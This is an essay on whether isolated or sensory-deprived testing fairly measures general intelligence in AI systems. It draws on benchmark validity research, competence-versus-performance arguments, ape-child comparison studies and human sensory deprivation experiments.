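# Whether isolated and sensory-deprived testing is a fair test of general intelligence in artificial systems

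## The isolated test and the objection to it

An isolated test cuts an artificial system off from something it could otherwise use, whether sensation, action, tools, prior knowledge or the outside world. Researchers do this for practical reasons, such as stopping the system from looking up the answers. A common objection is that this is like judging a person by what they produce in a sensory deprivation tank (a dark, soundproof bath of body-warm water) or an empty white room. Even a very capable person would produce little there, and nobody would conclude that they lacked intelligence. By the same reasoning, an artificial system that fails in isolation may still be generally intelligent.

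General intelligence is the ability to learn and to reach goals across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They treat this as a matter of degree, since even very simple things succeed in some environments and no finite being succeeds in all of them. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, add that the goal must be new to whoever is pursuing it, and that intelligence is a maximal capacity rather than usual behavior. People often don't use all their ability. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between a person's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity.

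That gap is between capability and performance. Capability is what a system can do under some suitable conditions, whether or not a given test brings it out. Performance is what the system does under the conditions of a particular test. An isolated test measures performance, and the dispute is about what that performance shows about capability.

Much of the dispute now concerns language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then write and answer questions in reply to a prompt. An agent is a system that acts towards a goal, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action. Many current agents are language models with added software that lets them run programs or browse the web. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark designers usually fix the questions in advance. According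 to the letter *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, AI teams therefore end up tuning their models to the published questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence.

### Five kinds of isolation

A person in the tank receives almost no information, while a person in the white room can look around, walk and touch the walls but finds almost nothing to learn from or change. Tests of artificial systems add restrictions unlike those in either situation.

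- Input deprivation: the system receives no information from outside. An example is a language model left running with no prompt, no files and no messages.
- Empty environment: the system can sense and act but finds almost nothing to learn from or change. An example is a robot with working cameras and arms in a bare room.
- Passive testing: the system sees material that others have chosen and cannot act to get more. An example is a written exam in which a model must answer a hundred questions without looking anything up, asking for clarification or trying anything out.
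- Knowledge withholding: developers or testers keep chosen facts, texts or skills from the system, so that it must work them out. An example is a model whose training data stop at the year 1900, and which must arrive at relativity by itself.
- Closed environment: the system works inside a computer environment with no connection to the live internet or other outside systems. An example is an agent that repairs faults in a sealed copy of a software project.

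A system can face one of these conditions without the others. A text-only exam is passive, but it can be rich in information, because a question may come with a long case file and the model still has everything it learned in training. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing relied on questions and answers being able to bring in almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem.

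A tester can also withhold knowledge from a system and still let it act. The model with the 1900 cut-off comes from a thought experiment in *Testing AGI in an Alien Universe*, a personal blog post by Dhadge (2026), who finds the experiment too narrow because it covers only physics. The model lacks later physics but can run experiments, with a simulation supplying the results. The agent in the sealed software project can do even more, since it can read and change the code and run it as often as it likes. Other tests combine restrictions. In the benchmark *AGITB* (2025), an untrained model must predict streams of binary signals, which need not resemble sights, sounds or anything else in the world. The model must pass every test in the benchmark to count as a general intelligence.

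So the word "isolated" settles little until one knows what is missing. What holds of the tank may be false of the exam.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how schools turned the early intelligence research of Charles Spearman, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon into exams that required written answers to prearranged questions. They say this preference for writing, strongest in English-speaking education, later shaped how people view and pursue artificial intelligence.

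### The objection, premise by premise

The objection seems to have no single author. It recurs in essays, forum threads and readers' comments, mostly as a quick comparison, so its steps seldom appear in full. They are these:

1. A general intelligence does its work in exchange with an environment: it takes in information, acts, and uses what follows.
2. Isolation removes this exchange or thins it.
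3. A capable human would also fail under the same isolation.
4. Therefore failure in isolation is not good evidence that general intelligence is absent.

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) gives the most detailed support for premises 1 and 2. Barack and Jaegle start with the example of a simple circuit. A battery can produce current, a wire can carry it and a socket can pass it to a bulb, but only the whole circuit has the disposition to light the bulb. They argue that intelligence is likewise a disposition to perform tasks, and that it belongs to an agent together with its context, meaning its surroundings, other agents, language and technology. If the context changes, the agent's performance will generally change too.

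Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is bound to particular contexts and tasks, and that no common scale can rank different agents. Accepting all of this would be awkward for the objection, because a test in rich surroundings would then not reveal a general intelligence inside the system either. The objection needs only the weaker claim that an ability may belong to the system itself and still need suitable conditions to show. Gignac and Szodorai say something close to this about people. They write that human cognitive abilities cannot manifest themselves without the capacity to process sensory input, and give memory span as an example. Someone who can neither hear nor see a list of digits cannot repeat it, however good their memory.

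Premise 3 is harder to assess than it looks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all human plans would quickly fail in interstellar space, the deep sea or the centre of a star. But an unprotected person would die in these places, so the examples are little evidence of how well a living person thinks in isolation. A commenter on the forum post *General intelligence test* describes a more useful case, a world in which whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. A human there would survive for a while but behave stupidly, because every lesson from experience would be misleading.

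The tank is a milder case than either. The person can still remember and reason but receives no new information, so whether they fail depends on the task. Nobody in a sealed tank can find out whether it is raining outside, but a mathematician might still make progress on a proof. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s on how far isolation also damages thinking itself. Premise 3 is therefore safe for tasks that require fresh information or action, but doubtful for tasks that a person could finish from memory.

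Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the extreme example of a server with a language model on it, left in the desert without a power source, where it will accomplish nothing. They suggest that treating this as evidence that the model lacks general intelligence risks being as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for their poor skills in the sea.

A small calculation makes the same point where the system does work. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

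$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from the tosses seen so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails the estimate is about two thirds, so a predictor that follows the rule has learned the bias. Before the first toss the estimate is one half, the same answer as that of a predictor that always says "one half". A tester who shows the two predictors no tosses therefore cannot tell which one can learn. A third predictor, built with the knowledge that the coin lands heads 73% of the time, would beat them both on the first toss. Input deprivation thus favours what a system already knows and hides its ability to learn. The rule and these figures come from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, which used them for a different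 purpose, to show that some methods of prediction are more general than others.

### The opposing view

The opposing view is that a general intelligence should cope with poor conditions, because "general" means able to cope with the unfamiliar. A system that succeeds only with every support in place may owe its success to the supports. The forum post *The flawed Turing test* advises testers to mix up the conditions, add requirements, change what they measure and "be unfair", in ways that a genuine intelligence could handle and an overtrained narrow program could not. The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further in a definition that Gignac and Szodorai review, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. If he is right, intelligence ordinarily operates under scarcity, and imposing scarcity does not distort a test of it.

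Human abilities are some evidence for this view. The AI researcher François Chollet, to whom MIRI was replying, had argued that human intelligence is specialised for the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialised for being an octopus. MIRI answered that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. Evolution did not prepare humans for the Moon, but their reasoning still works there because it needs little more than past experience that remains a guide to what will happen.

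Isolation can also show what the system itself contributes, whereas an agent with a search engine may return an answer that somebody else worked out. MIRI gives the contrasting example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor had started from a large store of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with none and reached a level far above human players in three days, so its skill can't have come from copying those games. However, it had a board and could play against itself without limit, which gave it as much experience as it could use. The example is therefore strong evidence for withholding human knowledge from a system during a test, but not for withholding sensory input.

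Some restrictions make a test fairer. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A written exchange prevents appearance and running speed from affecting the judgement.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. MIRI grants that humans would also stop functioning in a universe where the future bore no describable relation to the past. The other side's "be unfair" applies only if a genuine intelligence could deal with whatever the tester does. They still dispute which restrictions meet that condition, and the answer may differ between denying a system a reference book and denying it any contact with the world.

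### Isolation during a test and isolation during development

An adult who enters a sensory-deprivation tank keeps a lifetime of learning, unlike a child who grows up in isolation. In the essay that MIRI answered, Chollet wrote that children raised in the wild from their earliest years do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later, though he called the evidence relatively scarce. Turing had made a related point in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, that people realize their potential for human intelligence only with suitable education.

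The objection changes when the isolation happens during development. If a system never had what it needed to learn, its failure on a later test may be accurate, because the ability never formed. Step 4 then no longer holds for that system, and its failure is good evidence that it lacks general intelligence. The failure is still poor evidence about the design, which might have produced a general intelligence under better training.

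The human case also does not transfer directly to machines. MIRI compares the isolated child with the visual cortex, which develops badly without visual input. Light was always present while the species evolved, so there was no selection for a cortex that could develop in the dark. Such a cortex may still be possible, and an engineer might be able to build a system that learns from much less than a child receives.

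Biologists have withheld particular information from young animals to find out what the animals know innately, a method the ethologist Konrad Lorenz named the "deprivation experiment". *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, a philosophical discussion of the method, describes a stickleback that has had no chance to learn that its rivals have red bellies. The experimenter then presents a red-bellied rival, or a dummy of one. If the fish responds with its species' typical fighting behaviour, Lorenz concludes that it had the information from birth. Knowledge withholding in AI has a similar design. The developer controls what the system could have learned, so a later success must have some other source.

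Arguments about the body need the same distinction. Tan and Jaiswal, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make two claims about embodiment, meaning a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. They hold that it is necessary for achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that it is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly. Either claim could be true without the other. A system might need a body to learn about the world but then be able to prove its understanding in writing. Or it might learn enough from text but persuade sceptics only after it had done practical tasks, such as those in a kitchen.

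For language models, isolation during a test is easy to confuse with isolation during training. A reader of The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, imagined a human in a sealed, soundproof black box who receives nothing but black and white text on a screen. This resembles the deprivation tank, but the reader used it for the opposite purpose, to suggest a limit on what current language models could ever do. A human would enter the box already knowing what rain and furniture are, whereas a model trained only on text has never had anything else to learn from. Giving the model images, tools or room to experiment should reduce failures caused by the test conditions, but it may do little about failures caused by training until the model has had a chance to learn from these additions.

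## What failure and success under restriction can show

A system may fail an isolated test because of its own limits or because of the test conditions. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from tests of traits such as personality, which testers can't observe directly and must infer from people's answers. Testers have to infer general intelligence too. If scores on an isolated test depend mainly on the missing input or tools, the test has low construct validity for general intelligence, even if testers run it carefully.

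AI benchmarks are often weak in this respect. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, so a model may solve the problem and still lose the mark because it fails to follow the format. Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure such side skills separately. If a reasoning test requires world knowledge, for example, they would first test the model on that knowledge and then adjust the reasoning score. A tester could treat isolation in the same way and measure how much the missing condition lowers performance before interpreting a failure.

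### Capability behind a poor performance

The gap between capability and performance has a close parallel in linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance. A native English speaker may say "swimmed" by accident and still know the right form.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applied the distinction to machines, taking research on infants as a model. When psychologists showed infants some objects resting on a surface and others floating without support, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. Babies still drop their favourite toys as if they did not know this, probably because of poor motor control.

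Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. The second bears directly on the deprivation tank, because it lets researchers test the claim that a capable human would also fail. In one case, an image classifier confidently labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle. A person would normally describe the bars, but the classifier could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose among labels from that list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. So the restriction explained part of the strange answer, though people could still have disagreed with the machine in many cases.

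A fair comparison can also confirm that an ability is missing. Firestone reports that Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone looked for unfair conditions and found none. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, nobody had tailored the images to people, and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. The networks' failure is therefore good evidence that they lacked the ability.

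Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They complain that researchers apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, doubting a model's successes but accepting its failures. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

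The way a question is asked can hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In one task, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked directly which sentence it gave a higher probability. The direct check generally gave better scores. Across most of their tasks, the gap was larger in smaller models, although one family of models showed no clear trend and one of the four tasks showed no significant effect. If isolation works the same way, it lowers the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones, and an isolated test will exaggerate the difference between them.

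Hu and Frank add that a test with fewer side demands is purer, but not necessarily easier. For example, using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder without adding a side demand, while turning the sums into word problems also tests reading.

### A worked example

According to *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper on arguments against attributing minds to language models, a tester may infer from a failure that a system lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system having it. Isolation often provides such an explanation. How good the explanation is depends on how often a system that has the ability would fail in the same conditions.

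Suppose a tester can give a system either an open test or an isolated one, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is capable. The pass rates below are invented.

| | Capable systems pass | Incapable systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | 90% | 5% |
| Isolated test | 10% | 1% |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the system is capable (C) after it fails (F):

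$$P(C \mid F)=\frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)+P(F \mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}$$

For example, a group of 200 systems might include 100 capable and 100 incapable ones, so each has a 50% chance of being capable before testing. If 10 capable systems and 95 incapable ones fail the open test, a system that fails it has about a 9.5% chance of being capable (10 of 105). If 90 capable systems and 99 incapable ones fail the isolated test, a system that fails it still has about a 48% chance of being capable (90 of 189), so the tester learns almost nothing from the failure.

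| Result | Chance that the system is capable |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| Fails the open test | 9.5% |
| Fails the isolated test | 48% |
| Passes the isolated test | 91% |
| Passes the open test | 95% |
| Passes the open test, if memorised answers let 30% of incapable systems pass | 75% |

Ten capable systems pass the isolated test and only one incapable system does, so a pass raises the probability that a system is capable to about 91%. If no system can pass the open test by cheating or memory, passing it is slightly better evidence. But if memorised answers let 30 of the 100 incapable systems through, a pass on the open test raises the probability only to 75%, making it weaker evidence than a pass in isolation.

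This asymmetry is the main reason the objector can be right that failure in isolation shows little while the defender is also right that success there can show a lot. The tester will usually see a failure, the uninformative result, because only 11 of the 200 systems pass. Even ten failures on ten independent isolated tests would lower the probability only to about 28%, still far above the figure for a single failure on the open test. Real tests that share a restriction are not independent, because the same missing condition may cause every failure.

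The asymmetry comes from the pass rates, and isolation does not guarantee it. If 80% of capable systems passed despite the restriction, a failure would lower the probability that a system is capable to about 17%. A pass is convincing only because incapable systems rarely pass. If 5% of them could pass by guessing, a pass would raise the probability only to about 67%. Guessing could easily succeed that often on an isolated multiple-choice test with few questions.

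### Apes, children and dogs

Animal psychologists have argued for decades about unequal test conditions, mostly in debates over whether apes understand what others see, know and intend. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine studies that compared apes directly with children and credited the children with greater ability. They list five differences between the groups, besides species, that confounded the comparison.

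- Testing environment: the apes were in cages and the children were not.
- Preparation: most of the apes had grown up in institutions, with little experience of human pointing, while the children had seen people point every day.
- Sampling: researchers used whichever captive apes were available but recruited children mostly through advertisements. One study accepted only infants who already pointed, and set no such condition for the apes.
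- Procedure: the two groups did different versions of the task.
- Age: one study compared 12-month-old children with apes whose average age was 19.

The first four applied to all nine studies and the difference in age to eight of them.

In one of these studies, van der Goot and colleagues put toys less than 2 metres from the children and food 6 metres from the apes. About half the children pointed from where they were. None of the ten apes gestured until it had crossed the 6 metres, and the researchers concluded that only humans grasp the common ground that makes pointing from afar useful. When Leavens and other colleagues presented food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, about half gestured without coming closer. Matching the distance was enough to remove the contrast, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

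Preparation is a harder problem because it involves the subject's development. Two of the apes in another of the nine studies had grown up among people. Leavens found that these two followed a pointing gesture about as well as the children did, which the average for all the apes had hidden. An ape that has never learned what pointing means is like a system isolated during development, and its failure is poor evidence about what apes as a species can learn. Leavens and colleagues note that children take about nine months from birth to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. They would consider a species incapable only if it still failed after very extensive training.

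Researchers on the other side had already answered similar criticisms. Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied to the primatologist Christophe Boesch that experimenters control for most of these threats, and that no evidence showed that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. Haun and Tomasello (2016), in *How to Compare Across Species*, responded to objections about cage barriers by citing a study that put barriers in front of both children and chimpanzees, and in which the children still imitated more. Leavens and colleagues nonetheless count that study among those whose testing environments differed, so the two sides disagree even about whether it matched the conditions.

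Haun and Tomasello also reject the idea that fairness means identical treatment, and prefer conditions that are psychologically equivalent. They argue that being raised in a human home suits a child's species but not a chimpanzee's. This is a good reply to demands for identical treatment, and it applies to machines too, since a text prompt and a spoken instruction may be equivalent without being alike. But it does not explain why a fair test should put the food three times as far away as the toys.

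In *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, Clark and Leavens (2019) tested the effect of a barrier directly, on pet dogs. In the task they used, an experimenter points at one of two cups and the animal gets food if it chooses that cup. A review they cite found that 99% of the primates in published versions of the task were behind a barrier, compared with fewer than 1% of the dogs. In their first study, each dog was tested both inside and outside a child's playpen. The playpen made no significant difference to correct choices, although the dogs more often chose neither cup when inside it. In the second study, which used separate groups and a different pointing gesture, the dogs without a barrier beat chance and the dogs behind one did not, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The playpen apparently made dogs more hesitant, but the evidence that it hid an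 understanding of pointing is weak.

Removing an obstacle does not always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with people and taught him American Sign Language. Firestone recounts that Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. In other areas, better tests have led researchers to credit apes with more ability. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, writes that 25 years earlier there were only a few, conflicting findings about apes' understanding of other minds. He writes that research since then has shown that apes understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, and use this when competing.

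### Which conditions belong to the ability

Examiners face a similar question when a candidate cannot take a test in its usual form. A blind candidate given a printed algebra paper will score zero, and that score won't measure their algebra. A braille version removes the problem without making the algebra any easier. But reading the test aloud would ruin a test of how well children read print, because someone else would be doing the reading that the test is meant to measure. And no change of format would let a blind candidate show skill at interpreting X-ray images by eye, since sight is part of that skill.

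The same accommodation can thus be right for one test and wrong for another. Hu and Frank informally describe a task demand as a feature that creates challenges unrelated to the capacity the task is designed to measure. A tester therefore has to define the ability before deciding whether a missing condition is irrelevant to it. The condition is probably irrelevant if the ability can be fully described without it. Algebra, for example, can be described without mentioning sight, and learning from others can be described without mentioning manual dexterity. Yet *The lemur baseline*, a comparison of lemurs with monkeys and apes, notes that one social learning task required the animals to shake a tube or push a stick into it, which may have been too difficult for species with limited dexterity.

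A second check is to restore what the restriction took away and see which systems improve. A braille algebra exam won't help a blind candidate who never learned algebra, whereas a sheet of answers would help anyone who could read it. In the invented example, lifting the isolation raises the pass rate of capable systems from 10% to 90%, but that of incapable systems only from 1% to 5%, as expected when a tester removes an obstacle. If the incapable systems' pass rate rose to 30% instead, some of what the tester restored would have been help with the answers.

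This second check needs independent evidence of who has the ability. Examiners can usually draw on a candidate's earlier work, but with an AI system there may be only other tests, which could share the same fault. Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying the model's internal computations to find out whether a side factor is causing the failure. They warn that this can mislead too, because researchers may find a pattern inside a network that contributes little to what the network does.

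General intelligence is harder to test fairly than algebra because it covers so much. A defender of isolated tests who accepts Pei Wang's definition of intelligence will say that coping with scarcity is part of the ability. That would justify giving a system little information or little time, but not withholding all information about something it has to find out, since adapting cannot supply a missing fact.

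### The notebook

Suppose a system solves a long problem with a blank notebook but fails without one. It might be less intelligent than a system that needs no notebook, or the tester might have deprived it unfairly. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who cannot solve a mathematics problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Few teachers would conclude that the student could not do the mathematics.

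Language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought, much as a person might use a notebook. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a Transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if it has to answer in a single pass. Each step it writes down extends what it can compute. A tester who forbids written working is therefore measuring how much the model can do in a single pass.

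A system can also work through a problem without writing anything down or using words. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can revise its internal state many times before it answers. One test sentence described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, and who had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few revisions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". It received no new information between the two answers, so its early failure was a poor guide to what it could do.

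A blank notebook passes both checks when the ability being tested is solving problems with many steps. That ability can be described without mentioning where the intermediate results are kept, and blank pages are little use to a solver who has no idea how to proceed. The notebook fails the first check if the ability is holding many things in mind at once, because it then does the work that the test should measure. A notebook that already contains worked solutions fails the second check, because it could help even a solver who has no idea how to proceed.

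Tools that perform part of the task are harder to judge, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat average human performance on letter puzzles, in which a change to one string of letters has to be applied to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter (a program that runs code). Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible, and point out that people must also keep track of positions but can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

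Webb and colleagues have a good case for allowing the interpreter if the claim is about analogy, but a weaker one if it is about general intelligence, because a general intelligence should be able to count. The broader the ability being tested, the fewer of the test's demands are irrelevant to it. One weakness is still not decisive, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even a system with outstanding general intelligence can fail at tasks that look obvious to people.

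Both answers to the notebook question are partly right. A system that needs a notebook will reach its goals in slightly fewer environments than an otherwise equal system that does not, so it is slightly less generally intelligent. The difference is small wherever there is something to write on, and humans have the same weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list very limited working memory among the shortcomings of human thought, and note that people cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A tester who takes the notebook away and then reports that the system cannot solve the problem is still wrong.

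### What success leaves open

Success is also ambiguous, because two systems can reach the same answer by different methods. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring the method from the result commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any general intelligence would pass a test, a system that passes is not necessarily a general intelligence, because it may have used a method that works only for that test.

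Roitblat illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Someone cuts two opposite corners, both red, off a chequerboard of 64 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover the 62 that remain? One solver could try every arrangement and find that none works. Another could notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, but the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. A third could have read the solution somewhere. All three will correctly answer no. A larger board would help tell them apart, because trying every arrangement soon takes far too long, while the colour argument still works immediately.

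An unfamiliar method can still be general. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a program with a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not deal with a new sum. But a network that had learned a general procedure for adding would be competent even if no human added that way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a related warning about visual reasoning in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain tasks needed feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary, so success at such tasks would not show that a machine had it.

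Roitblat is right about the logic, but a test result can be strong evidence without being proof. The worked example already accounts for the possibility of another method by including the rate at which incapable systems pass. Isolation makes success more convincing only if it lowers that rate. Cutting off a search engine stops a system from looking up the chequerboard puzzle during the test, but the system may have memorised a solution in training, and the tester needs a new puzzle to rule that out.

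Even a new puzzle tests ability at only one kind of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assumptions about ability on other types. A system that solves unfamiliar tiling puzzles in complete isolation may have a general method for tiling and still be unable to plan a journey.

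## What isolation does to human thinking and test scores

The objection assumes that a capable human would also fail in isolation. Psychologists have tested something close to this since 1951, when Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University began paying students to lie in a cubicle and do nothing. *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), a review of two decades of this research, reports that Hebb's group wanted to understand brainwashing, then a new word from the Korean War, and why people's attention lapses during monotonous work such as watching a radar screen.

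### The McGill experiments

Bexton, Heron and Scott reported the first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room for as long as they were willing to stay. Frosted goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips limited touch, and the hum of a fan covered other sounds. The students still received plenty of light and noise but got almost no information from them. Zubek calls this perceptual deprivation and reserves the term sensory deprivation for darkness and silence, which are closer to conditions in the tank.

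In the experiments that gave isolation its reputation for impairing thought, students who had been isolated for several days did worse on verbal fluency (producing many words quickly), anagrams and number problems. Their digit span (the longest string of digits they could repeat) and their ability to learn associations did not decline.

That reputation came mostly from other findings. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) described hallucinations, childish emotional responses, disturbed vision and altered brain waves. Zubek writes that other laboratories could not confirm the profound disturbances of vision, even after 14 days of isolation. The number of people who hallucinated depended heavily on how hallucination was defined. When Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in sensory deprivation for three days, 74% reported seeing something, if only lights or spots. Only 23% saw things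 they could not control, and 2% saw things that also seemed real, at least at first.

### Four days in the dark

Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, ran a much larger study for the US Army. They showed their cubicles to 551 soldiers of above-average intelligence for the army, and 401 volunteered. They randomly assigned 176 volunteers to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle and another 176 to live almost normally on the base. Random assignment mattered because volunteers tended to be younger and more venturesome than the men who refused, so comparing isolated volunteers with refusers would have confused the effects of isolation with those of temperament.

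The isolated men took four brief spoken tests in their cubicles, typically after 48, 72, 77 and 96 hours. They did worse than the controls on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including a vigilance test that required them to respond quickly to sounds. Despite these mixed results, they described severe boredom, unrealistic fears, a blurring of sleep and waking, and an inability to concentrate.

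The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early, and they had found the experience more stressful than those who stayed did. The later tests therefore missed many of the men who were coping worst, so the scores may understate the harm. But the controls usually took their tests in lighted rooms, so part of the difference may have come from the conditions during testing rather than the days of isolation before it.

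The study gives the objection some support, since a test of general intelligence would contain many complex tasks. But Myers and colleagues found only "some impairment" on these tasks. Men who had spent days in the dark could still understand the instructions and do the work, so they were far less helpless than the comparison with the tank suggests.

### Set tasks and a person's own thinking

A shorter experiment found no impairment from isolation. *Cognitive Test Performance Under LSD-25, Placebo and Isolation* (Goldberger, 1966) compared three groups of unemployed actors, with 14 people in each for most of the tests. One group lay in a lit room for eight hours, wearing translucent eyecups and hearing constant white noise. They then took the tests over an intercom without getting up. The second group took 100 micrograms of LSD, and the third took a placebo. Goldberger adjusted the scores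 for how well each person did on an ordinary day.

The tests included riddles that required people to keep several things in mind. For example, people had to name a colour that rhymes with the word for writing fluid, and find a number that gives 6 when doubled and added to 2.

| Average result | Placebo | Isolation | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words named in three minutes | 40.8 | 43.6 | 21.4 |
| Errors in counting backwards by sevens | 0.97 | 0.51 | 3.52 |
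| Errors on rhyming riddles | 2.01 | 2.28 | 4.43 |
| Errors on number riddles | 2.16 | 2.01 | 4.90 |
| Comprehension of long passages | 7.30 | 8.81 | 5.05 |

None of the differences between isolation and placebo was statistically significant, and the isolated group had the better average on every measure except the rhyming riddles. The LSD results show that the tests could detect a large impairment, but with so few people, Goldberger could have missed a small one.

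The control group also affects what the result means. The people on placebo spent about eight hours in a dimly lit room. They were often as bored as the isolated group, and angrier, because the promised "interesting" effects never came. Goldberger therefore found that losing meaningful sensory input did no more measurable harm than a long, dull day, which may itself have lowered everyone's scores.

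Goldberger proposed that a task from outside is enough to restore normal thinking in most people, at least while the task lasts. On this view, isolation weakens the ability to start and sustain a task of one's own. Some subjects had arrived with plans or problems to think about but later admitted that they could not concentrate on them for long. Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, a magazine report on the McGill experiments, similarly described students who welcomed mental arithmetic over the intercom but mostly failed when the interruptions stopped and they tried to think about their studies.

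This makes the tank a bad place for a mathematician to work, even on a proof that needs no new information, because nobody there is asking for the proof. But the evidence is weak. It comes from people's own reports, and Goldberger acknowledged that nobody had systematic information about how people think when idle in ordinary life. Testing people could not easily settle the matter, because the test would itself be an outside task, which is supposed to restore their thinking.

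Goldberger went further and predicted that no properly controlled test would show a group decline after a day of isolation. A storytelling study by Suedfeld, Grissom and Vernon counts against this. They asked people who had spent a full day in sensory deprivation to invent the most detailed story they could. The stories were at least a third shorter than before, while those of the controls had not changed. The experimenters had set this task, so an outside request did not fully restore normal performance. In shorter studies, Goldberger's isolated actors told stories as long as those of the placebo group after eight hours, and Zubek reports that an 18-hour study also found no significant drop. Both the length of isolation and the freedom the task allows seem to matter.

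### Arousal, expectation and stress

The psychologist Peter Suedfeld explained the mixed results by arousal, meaning how alert and driven a person is. In his theory, a lack of stimulation raises arousal because it works something like hunger, driving a person to seek information. Performance improves as arousal rises, up to a point, and then declines. It peaks at a lower level of arousal on complex tasks than on simple ones, so the same rise in arousal can improve vigilance and worsen storytelling. Zubek points out that this would also explain why exercise or meaningful stimulation during isolation reduces the impairment, and why scores tend to be worse during isolation than just after it.

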